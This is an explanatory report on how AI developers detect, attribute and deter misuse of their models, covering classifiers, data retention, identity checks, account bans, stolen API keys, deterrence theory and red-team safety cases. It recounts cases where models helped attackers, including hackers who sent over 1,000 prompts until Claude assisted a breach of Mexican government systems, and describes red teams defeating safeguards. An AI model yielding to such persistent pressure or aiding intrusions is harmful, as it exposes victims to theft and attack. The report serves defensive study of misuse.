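| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Flagged and confirmed by a reviewer | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| Flagged and linked to a banned account | 450 | 100 | 82% |

Reviewing the 10,899 flagged accounts by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 5,450 hours, or six hours for every misuser among them. Ten reviewers working 40 hours a week would need more than 13 weeks. The ordinary 30-day logs would be gone by then, which is a practical reason to keep flagged conversations longer.

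If the developer banned everyone the reviewers confirmed as a misuser, 500 innocent people would lose their accounts. This would hardly weaken deterrence, because an innocent user's chance of a ban would still be only 1 in 20,000, but it would be unfair to them and would require some way to appeal. Reviewers also miss some misusers, which in the example lowers the overall chance of detection from 90% to 81%.

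The developer could instead set the classifier to flag fewer accounts. If it then caught 60% of misusers and wrongly flagged 0.01% of other users, reviewers would have only about 1,600 accounts to check, but the classifier would miss 400 misusers.

### Linking conversations and accounts

Some misuse is hard to recognise in any single conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who repeatedly test a model's safeguards, coordinate across several accounts or present a threat as routine research. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes the same point about the most sophisticated misuse, which can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. It concludes that checking each exchange and discarding it immediately is not enough.

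A link between accounts is weaker evidence if innocent people often share that kind of link. A misuser's colleagues, for example, may have accounts linked to the misuser's without knowing about the misuse. An investigator has to work out what the link means and, separately, who is behind the accounts.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team carries out such investigations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes in unusual detail what this team and the company's automated safeguards found. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. The researchers selected these from all the accounts banned in that period because there was enough detail about them to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attackers' techniques.

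They summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary and matched them to the database, which gave 13,873 observations. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user appeared to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added these components rather than multiplying them, so an account that had produced working malware could score highly even if nobody knew of a victim.

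About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for *lateral movement*, or getting from one computer to others inside a network an attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's shorter summary, reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The only account holder the researchers describe as reaching the maximum score of 100 ran a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its operators had Claude carry out many stages of the attacks with little human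 involvement. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of autonomous, multi-step work.

### Why a list of bans gives no detection rate

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, citing more requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The way accounts were selected could also have contributed, if investigators documented serious cases more thoroughly later in the year.

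The study cannot show what proportion of misusers Anthropic catches, because nobody knows how many go undetected. The 832 accounts it covers would be 83% of the total if 1,000 accounts had misused Claude in this way, but 8% if 10,000 had. Anthropic also banned more accounts than the study covers, so 832 understates the number caught.

A developer could roughly estimate what share of misuse it detects by comparing its own findings with cases that outsiders discover. If security companies reported 50 accounts and the developer's systems had already flagged 20 of them, the developer would be detecting about 40% of misuse, assuming those 50 were typical. They probably would not be, because security companies mostly find attacks that have damaged someone or left traces on a victim's computers. The overlap would still be a better measure of detection than the number of bans.

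### Tips from victims, security firms and other developers

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered that hackers had used Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. The Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* reports that the hackers took 195 million identities from nine government systems, including tax, vehicle and birth records. Claude refused at first, but the hackers sent it more than 1,000 prompts and eventually got its help. They also turned to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it had found attempts to break its rules and that its models had refused them.

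Both companies banned the hackers' accounts, but the data had already been stolen. OpenAI thanked Gambit for contacting it. Anthropic said it had investigated and disrupted the activity, which leaves open whether its own systems noticed anything before Gambit did. In hindsight, hundreds of attempts to overcome refusals seem like a pattern that a search across conversations should find, even though a real-time filter that judges each prompt separately could easily miss it.

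Outside investigators have an advantage because they can see what happened on the victim's side. A request to examine a database may look like ordinary maintenance to the model's developer, but the database's owner knows that nobody authorised it. If a security company finds the intrusion and reports it while the developer's records still exist, the developer can use them to work out what else the same account did.

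Developers also need to share information with each other, because a misuser can use several models in one operation and each developer might see only part of it. Google's security researchers found a spying group with links to China that used Claude, Gemini or Codex to write attack code and deceptive emails, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic passes technical evidence and investigative findings to partners in government and industry.

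Sometimes the first person able to notice misuse is a customer whose access has been stolen. The developer's records initially point to that customer rather than the attacker. In one case, an attacker obtained a model access key belonging to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated that the attacker used around $600,000 worth of credits, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

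### Attacks that finish before the review

In September 2026, Google described an attacker, apparently motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of that year. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other organisations. The campaign took less than six hours. The agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose without manual help.

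In six hours, the ten reviewers in the invented example could check 120 of their 10,899 flagged accounts. Checking the most serious flags first would help, but only if the classifier had rated this one as serious. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

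Attacks have since become more automated. In November, Google reported that an operator had built a system that compared web applications before and after security updates, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack on it without human involvement. The system, described in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), used several frontier models as well as models running locally, which no developer's logs would cover.

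Google's researchers think, though, that current attack systems give up stealth for speed, leaving traffic and code that make them easier to catch. In another case in the November report, a network of hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of model requests, but lost its access within about 24 hours. The thief who had METR's key kept it for three weeks, so the time to detection varies a lot.

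Detecting an attack afterwards is still useful because it can lead to a conviction and, if it happens within days, victims can change stolen passwords before criminals use them. To stop the attack itself, developers have to rely on denial. Anthropic has added filters to its most capable models that block prohibited cyber requests, such as requests to develop ransomware, as they arrive.

### The cost to privacy

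Keeping conversations for investigators also means keeping the confidential material of people who have done nothing wrong. People may discuss an illness with a model, and businesses may give it legal documents or unpublished financial results. Most people a classifier flags may well be innocent, as in the invented example, and Anthropic can keep flagged text for two years. Stored records can also leak, and what a developer learns from them may affect its legal liability.

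In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping requests and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered its most capable models, ending the option of zero data retention for those models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that privacy rules prevented banks, healthcare providers and law firms from adopting the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff. Anthropic replied that it needed the records to detect misuse across sessions and accounts, and that it never trains on business data without explicit permission. This did not help customers who were not allowed to give a supplier the data at all.

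OpenAI and Anthropic have since proposed ways to search for patterns without letting their staff read the text. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, leaves the content on the customer's infrastructure or encrypts it with keys that the customer controls. Automated checks look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share more information if it wants to appeal.

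Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the records in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems analyse recent activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, many of whom wanted flags reviewed by people already cleared to see their confidential material. This works well if the suspect is an employee or an intruder. But if the customer organisation itself were misusing the model, the flags would go to the organisation responsible, so Anthropic has to be careful about which customers it accepts.

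*Confidential computing*, another possible approach, uses hardware to hide data from a computer's operator, even while a program is processing it. A developer could use it to run a classifier on conversations that its employees cannot read.

All these approaches make human review harder for the developer. A reviewer who sees only the alert "cyber, high severity" cannot tell whether the classifier has flagged a criminal or a security professional, and has to rely on the customer to check. The alert may justify suspending an account, but a prosecutor would want the conversation and would have to get it from the customer. The customer may no longer have it, depending partly on how it manages its records.

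Until its new system is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible organisations zero retention for their internal use of its Fable models. For those customers, it therefore lacks the records it had described as necessary for finding the most sophisticated misuse.

OpenAI's rules let it withdraw zero retention from a particular customer, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff review it. This protects most customers' privacy until there is a reason for suspicion, but OpenAI starts keeping the text only after the activity that raised suspicion.

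## Identifying who is responsible

A classifier's flag identifies an account, which is enough to ban it but not to impose heavier penalties. Heavier penalties require an investigator to trace the harmful activity to an account, the account to a person, and sometimes the person to a state. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

### From activity to account

A developer that finds misuse in its own records usually knows which account was used, because each request to a hosted model comes with a login or an *API key*, a code that identifies the customer to bill. Finding the account is harder when the investigation starts from the damage. A company that discovers a break-in can examine its own servers and the attacker's traffic, but these may not show which model the attacker used, let alone which account.

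Evidence linking an attack to the use of a model is sometimes found on a computer the attacker used. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex leave a log of the user's prompts on the machine where they run. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of these logs from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the material online by accident. A recovered log can outlast the developer's own copy, and the developer can use its times and wording to search for the attacker's account. If the attacker ran an open-weight model, there is no developer account to find, so the log may be the only record of the prompts.

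### From account to person

A payment card can connect an account to a person through the bank that issued it, though the developer would normally need the police to get the bank's records. A card can also show that two accounts have the same owner. It helps less with a business account, where it identifies the company but not the employee who sent the requests. Free accounts have no payment details.

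In a *know-your-customer check*, a company verifies a customer's identity before giving them access. Anthropic now does this for some users of Claude. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks them for a government-issued photo ID, which goes to Persona, an identity-verification company. Anthropic says it shares the data with nobody else unless a valid legal process requires it to. That exception matters for deterrence because it gives the police a way to obtain a user's name.

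PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Anthropic may ask Claude users for ID during routine platform reviews or as a safety or compliance measure. Persona, which handles the verification, stores the ID and a selfie, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to decide an appeal. Anthropic has not said what share of users it will check. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* infers from Anthropic's help page that the company will check people selectively, based on signals tied to particular capabilities.

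Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals. Guru and colleagues explain that the company sends higher-risk requests that could help either an attacker or a defender through it, so that defenders can keep working. This gives security professionals a reason to identify themselves, and Anthropic some basis for distinguishing them from criminals who make the same requests.

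An identity check at sign-up gives the developer a name for every account. It also has a psychological advantage, since a user who has shown a passport knows that the company can identify them. But it takes identity documents from many people who will never misuse the model, and ID Tech Wire notes that privacy advocates object to AI platforms gathering identity data from millions of users as a condition of access. A check that appears only after suspicious activity spares most people, but a misuser who refuses it loses access without giving a name, so the developer cannot punish them.

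Conversations can include identifying details that the other records lack. People tell models their names, employers and home towns, and their language and working hours can narrow the search further. But nobody has verified this information. Someone who uploads a résumé may be editing it for a friend, and a novelist may describe a crime in the first person. Conversation content is therefore most useful when an investigator can compare it with independent evidence, such as a network address or a payment.

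### Stolen and resold access

Payment details and identity documents describe the owner of an account, who may not be the person using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, explains that a stolen AI key gives a criminal something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacker with political motives relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European parties, media organisations and think tanks. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took victims' AI keys during break-ins and used them for further attacks, so tracing those attacks through the account would have led to an earlier victim.

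Resale makes misuse harder to trace. Brokers pass stolen keys to fraudulent resellers, who sell access to many customers and replace keys as they run out. One customer's requests may then be spread over several keys that other customers also use. The developer can no longer assume that one person made all the requests from an account, and it is harder to recognise a long operation as a single attack.

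An identity check at sign-up does not identify someone who later takes over the account, because the rightful owner has already passed the check. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who took over sessions on other online services after the real customers had verified their identity.

Misusers' use of other people's accounts can greatly reduce the chance of attribution. In a hypothetical example, identity checks lead to the right person in 90% of cases where misusers have their own accounts and in none where they use somebody else's. If 40% of misusers use other people's accounts, the chance of attribution is 54%. Making the checks perfect would raise it only to 60%, whereas halving the use of other people's accounts would raise it to 72%. Stricter checks could even lower the chance of attribution if they drove more misusers to stolen accounts. With perfect checks but 60% of misusers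 on other people's accounts, it would be 40%.

The key's rightful owner can tell the investigator which sessions were their own, and may be able to work out when and how the key leaked. This can clear the owner and isolate the intruder's activity, but the investigator still has to identify the intruder.

### An attacker who revealed his name

OALABS, a security research group, investigated a case in 2026 in which the prompts led to the attacker, though the account led to the wrong person. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how the owner of a hacked server found an intruder using it to attack other organisations. The owner downloaded the intruder's files and shared them with OALABS. The files included working copies of Claude Code and Codex, with the logs of more than 1,000 sessions.

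The copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer, who used it for website design and other harmless projects. The logs show that an attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the entire Claude installation to another machine two weeks later. They also show both people using the same installation. An investigator who relied on the account's ownership could easily have suspected the developer.

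Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes how the attacker revealed identifying details in his own AI sessions. He asked Claude to help edit his résumé, which contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his own machines, he confirmed his home network address to the agent. From this and other evidence, the researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The sessions documented break-ins at at least 14 companies but did not confirm that he had made money from the stolen data.

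The résumé alone would have been weak evidence, especially because two people had produced the logs. The home address makes the identification much stronger because the attacker supplied it for a different reason. The identification is still the researchers' belief, and a court would want to test it.

The investigation depended on the attacker's mistakes. He ran the agents on a server that belonged to someone else, and he used the same agent for break-ins and job applications. More capable criminals presumably make fewer such mistakes, but Anthropic reports that one ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of his own server inside a victim's system. Amateurs are therefore probably easier to identify than professionals. This is somewhat encouraging, because amateurs may also gain the most from a model's help. The man in the OALABS case, for example, gave vague instructions and relied on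 Claude for most of the technical work.

### From person to state

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues reported in June 2026 that the operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The operators automated the attacks by connecting Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools.

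The targets suggest espionage, but they do not identify China, because other states also spy on governments and infrastructure. The methods do not identify a country either. They may once have pointed to a well-funded organisation, but Anthropic's September 2026 report says every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, has since adopted the same methods. It concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. The report describes the November 2025 campaign more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored".

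To connect a misuse campaign to a government, investigators need evidence about the operators, such as their employer, the servers they used, or links to earlier operations that others have attributed. Much of what a developer knows comes from users' private conversations with its model, which it cannot easily publish, so outsiders may have to accept some of its reasoning without being able to check it. A government considering sanctions would probably want to confirm the attribution with its own intelligence.

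Anthropic gives more of its reasoning in a case involving Russia. Hackers it calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, including Ukrainian and European government bodies and makers of military drones. One operator spoke Russian and used a known online alias. The targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage, and the attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian espionage group. An impostor could imitate any one of these features, but imitating all of them would be harder, and the public reports provide an outside check. Anthropic still says only that the evidence is "consistent with" Russian state involvement.

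Identifying the operators may not show whether a state sponsored them. Anthropic traced another operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, and identified two as undergraduates at a university in Hunan province. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The operators' system gathered the kind of military and political material that a state intelligence service would want, and they used AI to scout foreign governments. But when they broke into systems by hand, they concentrated on victims inside China. The students could have been working for the state, for a contractor, or for themselves in the hope of a job. A prosecutor could charge them in any of these cases, but a foreign government would have good reason to retaliate against China only if they were working for the state, or perhaps for a contractor.

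### A model of punishment under uncertainty

In the condition for deterring a misuser, the chance of attribution, *a*, was a fixed number. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that this chance also depends on what other attackers do. Its model is of cyberattacks between states, but the same logic applies wherever a defender has several suspects.

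The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and decides whether to use it. The defender then receives a *signal*, which is all the available information about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The signal might include the location of a server, the choice of target and the style of the code. Finally, the defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

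The defender can make three kinds of error:

- **False alarm:** the defender perceives an attack when there was none. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database. The hackers turned out to be working for the party's Michigan branch, which had hired them to simulate a Russian attack.
- **Detection failure:** the defender misses a real attack. Iran at first blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage for the damage that the Stuxnet computer worm did to its nuclear centrifuges.
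- **Misidentification:** the defender notices the attack but blames the wrong party. In 1998, the US Defense Department attributed break-ins at military networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the traffic seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

An attacker receives a private gain from attacking but suffers a loss if the defender retaliates. Even an innocent party faces some risk of mistaken retaliation, so the attacker's decision depends on how much attacking adds to that risk. The attacker goes ahead if the gain exceeds this added risk multiplied by the loss.

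Baliga and colleagues measure the defender's payoffs on a scale where the added cost of punishing an innocent party is 1. Retaliation brings a benefit *y* if the suspect is guilty and *y* − 1 if the suspect is innocent. On average, retaliation is therefore worth *y* minus the probability that the suspect is innocent, and the defender retaliates only when

y > 1 − probability that the suspect is guilty

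The standard of proof depends on the response. A developer might put *y* at 0.9 for closing an account, because it gains a good deal from stopping a misuser and can restore the account after a mistake. It would then act on any suspicion above 10%. A government might put *y* at 0.1 for sanctions against another state, in which case it would have to be more than 90% sure. (Both values are invented.)

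In a simple example without false alarms, there are two potential attackers, A and B, who are equally likely to get an opportunity. A particular clue appears in 60% of A's attacks and 30% of B's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that B was responsible when the clue appears is

(B's attack probability × 0.3) ÷ (A's attack probability × 0.6 + B's attack probability × 0.3)

If each attacks with probability 0.2 when able to, this is 0.06 ÷ 0.18, or 33%. The table shows how the defender's suspicion changes when they behave differently.

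| Case | A's attack probability | B's attack probability | Suspicion of A | Suspicion of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.2 | 67% | 33% |
| A attacks more | 0.6 | 0.2 | 86% | 14% |
| B then attacks more too | 0.6 | 0.5 | 71% | 29% |
| Both double from the start | 0.4 | 0.4 | 67% | 33% |

Suppose the defender's benefit from punishing B is 0.7, so it retaliates when its suspicion of B exceeds 30%. At the starting point, B faces retaliation whenever the clue appears, which happens in 30% of its attacks. Once A becomes more aggressive, suspicion of B falls to 14% and B can attack without being punished, although neither B nor the evidence has changed. B could raise its attack probability to 0.5 and stay below the threshold. This would in turn lower suspicion of A from 86% to 71%.

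Suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the other, so if both double their attack probabilities, suspicion of each stays the same. Baliga and colleagues use this property to prove that the model has only one equilibrium, or stable combination of strategies. In many economic models of crime waves, by contrast, the same conditions can produce either a high or a low level of crime.

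For AI misuse, this suggests that focusing on the most notorious group could be a mistake. If investigators readily blame a famous state-backed team for ambiguous attacks, less prominent misusers will have less to fear. Baliga and colleagues criticise American cyber strategy for a similar reason. They argue that focusing narrowly on Russia and China encourages other attackers, whose activity then gives Russia and China more cover.

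Adding a milder punishment can also weaken deterrence. In the model, adding a penalty at least as damaging to attackers as the existing one always helps, but an uncertain defender may use a milder one in place of the harsher one. For example, a developer that is unsure who controls an account might only close it, whereas without that option it would have asked the police to investigate. Developers still have reason to ban accounts, since bans also stop misuse, but this result is a reason not to let bans replace finding out who was responsible.

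### Better attribution and weaker deterrence

More information helps the defender if attackers don't change their behavior. But attackers may respond to the defender's new abilities, and Baliga and colleagues find that whether more information still helps depends on which error the defender reduces.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. Suppose that the clue also appears 5% of the time when nobody has attacked, and that one of the two attackers always has an opportunity. At the starting point in the table, these false alarms lower suspicion of A from 67% to 46% and suspicion of B from 33% to 23%, which is below the 30% threshold for retaliation. Removing them would put suspicion of B back above the threshold. This gives developers a reason to have people review flagged accounts, in addition to protecting innocent users.

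Detecting more attacks strengthens deterrence if the defender can correctly identify who carried out the newly detected ones. Detecting more also strengthens deterrence if detection and identification are independent, so that the defender detects more attacks of every kind without getting worse at telling attackers apart.

Missing an attack can be better for deterrence than detecting it without being sure who did it. In the second row of the table, the defender does not punish B when it sees the clue. If B's attacks stopped producing the clue, B would still go unpunished, but the defender could be certain that A was responsible whenever it saw the clue. This would deter A more without deterring B any less. A developer may still want to know about B's attacks in order to repair its safeguards, but the model does not include this benefit.

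Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence when different attackers' attacks are hard to tell apart. Suppose Iran could potentially be attacked by Israel or Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. The rest leave a sign that makes it 76% sure Israel was responsible, while a second sign appears only after Saudi attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

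Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it had been missing, but these leave the second sign, which previously pointed only to Saudi Arabia. Iran is no longer sure enough to retaliate when it sees that sign, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some Saudi attacks also leave the first sign, so Iran's confidence in blaming Israel drops below 75% too. In the end, Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity. A developer could have a similar problem if it detected many more attacks through resold accounts but could not tell them apart from those of a group it could previously identify.

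Deterrence can also weaken when a defender gets better evidence about attacks it was already willing to punish. In another example, the United States watches for North Korean attacks and sees a suspicious sign in 75% of attacks and 25% of the time when there is no attack. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, which it finds in 25% of attacks. The snippet proves North Korea's guilt, but its absence makes the suspicious sign less convincing, since a real attack might have contained it. The United States retaliates every time it finds the snippet, but after the suspicious sign alone it retaliates only a third of the time, down from two-thirds. The probability that North Korea attacks rises from 25% to 33%.

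Identity checks could similarly make misusers who avoid leaving a name safer than before. If most misusers leave a verified name, its absence counts somewhat in a suspect's favour, and investigators may become reluctant to act on language, working hours and other indirect evidence that used to be enough. Identity checks can still be worthwhile, because identifying more people may outweigh this effect, but the benefit could be smaller than one would expect from the number of verified accounts.

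These harmful effects depend on attackers knowing what the defender can do. If the defender improves in secret, attackers have no reason to change their behaviour, and the better information can only help the defender. But Baliga and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers would know nothing. Secrecy would also prevent the improvement from deterring anyone new.

In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), which describes an earlier version of the model, Baliga recommends responding very aggressively when the evidence meets the standard of proof and with more restraint when it is ambiguous. If defenders retaliate on ambiguous evidence, other attackers can exploit the policy by letting someone else take the blame. The 2020 paper reaches a related conclusion about defenders who can commit to retaliation in advance.

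### False flags

Some attackers run *false-flag operations*, in which they imitate another party so that the defender will blame it. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean network addresses. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

Baliga and colleagues extend their model to include an attacker who can choose whom to imitate. Other things being equal, this attacker prefers a party that attacks often, because the defender will readily believe it has attacked again. The attacker also prefers a party whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Evidence against such a party is usually correct, so a defender who finds it is less likely to suspect anyone else. An attacker therefore has reason to impersonate a group that investigators have learned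 to recognise from its habits.

A stolen AI account can mislead an investigation much as a false flag does, even if the thief only wants free access and does not care whom the developer blames. The consequences can be worse for the account's owner than for a government framed by a false flag, because the owner is usually a person or company without a government's means of rebutting an accusation. One way to limit the damage is to put the account's sessions in chronological order, as researchers did in the OALABS case. They could see when the intruder appeared, so they did not have to attribute all of the account's activity to its owner.

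The fear of false flags can also protect a guilty party. Baliga and colleagues think it helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks that appear to come from China. Because China has a reputation for such attacks, others have a reason to imitate it, which makes Chinese denials more plausible.

Another possible explanation for American restraint is that the government was certain who was responsible but decided that retaliation would do more harm than good. The model excludes this explanation because *y* is never negative, which makes retaliation always worthwhile if the defender knows who was responsible. Baliga and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that retaliation can disrupt an attack in progress, build a reputation that discourages later attacks, or satisfy a desire for revenge. The assumption is reasonable for a developer closing a fraudster's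 account, but less so for a government considering retaliation against a nuclear power or a major trading partner.

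## What an account ban costs a misuser

A ban is often the only penalty a developer can impose, and it applies to the account rather than the person. Someone who can get another account loses only the time, money and effort spent getting it.

### From a warning to a ban

Developers have several milder options than a ban. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* suggests that if an input filter keeps blocking a user's requests, the developer might warn the user, temporarily reduce their access or ban them. Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), lets the company slow down, suspend or end a violator's access, and block or change the model's answers.

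A warning leaves a misuser's access intact but tells them that someone is watching. That may still matter, since warning banners shortened intrusions in Maimon's experiments. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on violations across the customer's whole account. A company that builds a product on Claude can therefore get a warning for what its users do, which gives it a reason to police them. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, including members who have done nothing wrong.

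A developer can limit a user's access to capabilities on weaker suspicion than a ban would require. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post from an AI safety organisation, suggests that people might examine the most suspicious 0.2% of requests while the developer refuses the most suspicious 2% or sends them to a weaker model. Anthropic does something similar with Fable 5, one of its most capable models. When a classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An innocent user gets a somewhat worse answer but keeps the account. However, Redwood Research points out that a misuser also keeps the account and can go on testing the safeguards.

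OpenAI may disable a misuser's account, ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). But a banned user may lose little of their existing work. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, though it may restrict what they can export, depending on the violation.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of response, some of which affect every user: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, limits on its capabilities or features, prohibitions on certain uses, and shutting the model down.

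### The price of another account

In Becker's condition, the loss from a ban is roughly the cost of getting access again. The fraudster in the earlier example could make $20,000 more from scam messages than from anything else. Suppose getting a replacement account takes five days that the fraudster could have spent earning $300 a day from lawful work. Each ban then costs the fraudster $1,500. Even a certain ban would not be a deterrent, because the fraudster would have to expect 14 bans before the fraud stopped being worthwhile. If getting a replacement took half a day, the fraudster would have to expect 134.

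A single ban may barely affect an operation with many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude so that they could train their own models on the answers. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Closing 100 of them would have removed less than 0.5% of the network's accounts, and only until the replacements arrived. Copying a model's abilities may not be misuse in the same sense as fraud, but a ban would do no more harm to a fraud group with the same supply of accounts.

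Anthropic has responded by looking for coordinated activity across many accounts, sharing technical evidence with other developers and cloud providers, and tightening verification for the account types these networks used most. If it finds a whole network, it can close thousands of accounts at once, which sets the operator back far more than losing them one at a time.

A banned individual can also return. OpenAI's system for recognising banned users missed a second account belonging to the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, reported this in a letter to the Canadian government and promised to strengthen the system.

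Anthropic's account bans have risen steeply, from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These totals are not counts of misusers, because one network may account for tens of thousands of bans, and Anthropic also bans people for signing up from countries where it does not offer Claude.

Appeals give a little information about mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it overturned about 3%. The company could have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because most banned users did not appeal, and some of them may have been innocent.

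### Why the number of requests matters

Bans work better against harms that take many requests, because each request gives the developer another chance to notice. Redwood Research gives the example of an attacker who needs 100 answers to build a biological weapon. If monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each request, it has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of the 100. The table shows the same calculation for fewer requests.

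| Requests needed | Chance of at least one detection | Average number of detections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 |
| 30 | 79% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5 |

The middle column gives the chance of stopping the attacker if the first ban is final. The last column gives the average number of bans an attacker who can always come back would receive before finishing. Redwood Research therefore wants the developer to check customers' identities before giving them access to a model with dangerous biological knowledge. These checks make it hard to get a second account and possible to prosecute the attacker. Redwood concedes that bans may not be effective for general-purpose services without such checks.

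The calculation assumes that each request has a separate 5% chance of detection. An attacker who had found a dependable way past the monitoring would face much less risk on every request, and each additional request would add much less to the developer's chance of catching them. Even at 5%, if 200 people made the attempt, on average about one would finish undetected. Redwood Research suggests that if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models, the developer should shut down the service or make its monitoring considerably more reliable.

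### Measuring the delay

If bans delay misusers without stopping them, a developer needs to know how long the delay is and how many people it discourages. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could estimate both. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm with a hosted model's help.

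The main test measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward causing the harm, and the developer hires a *red team* to defeat the safeguards and get the requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results are then plotted as a curve of requests answered against time spent.

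The testers keep their accounts throughout. When the developer would have banned a tester, it tells them so and adds time to their score. Real bans would leave the red team less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic.

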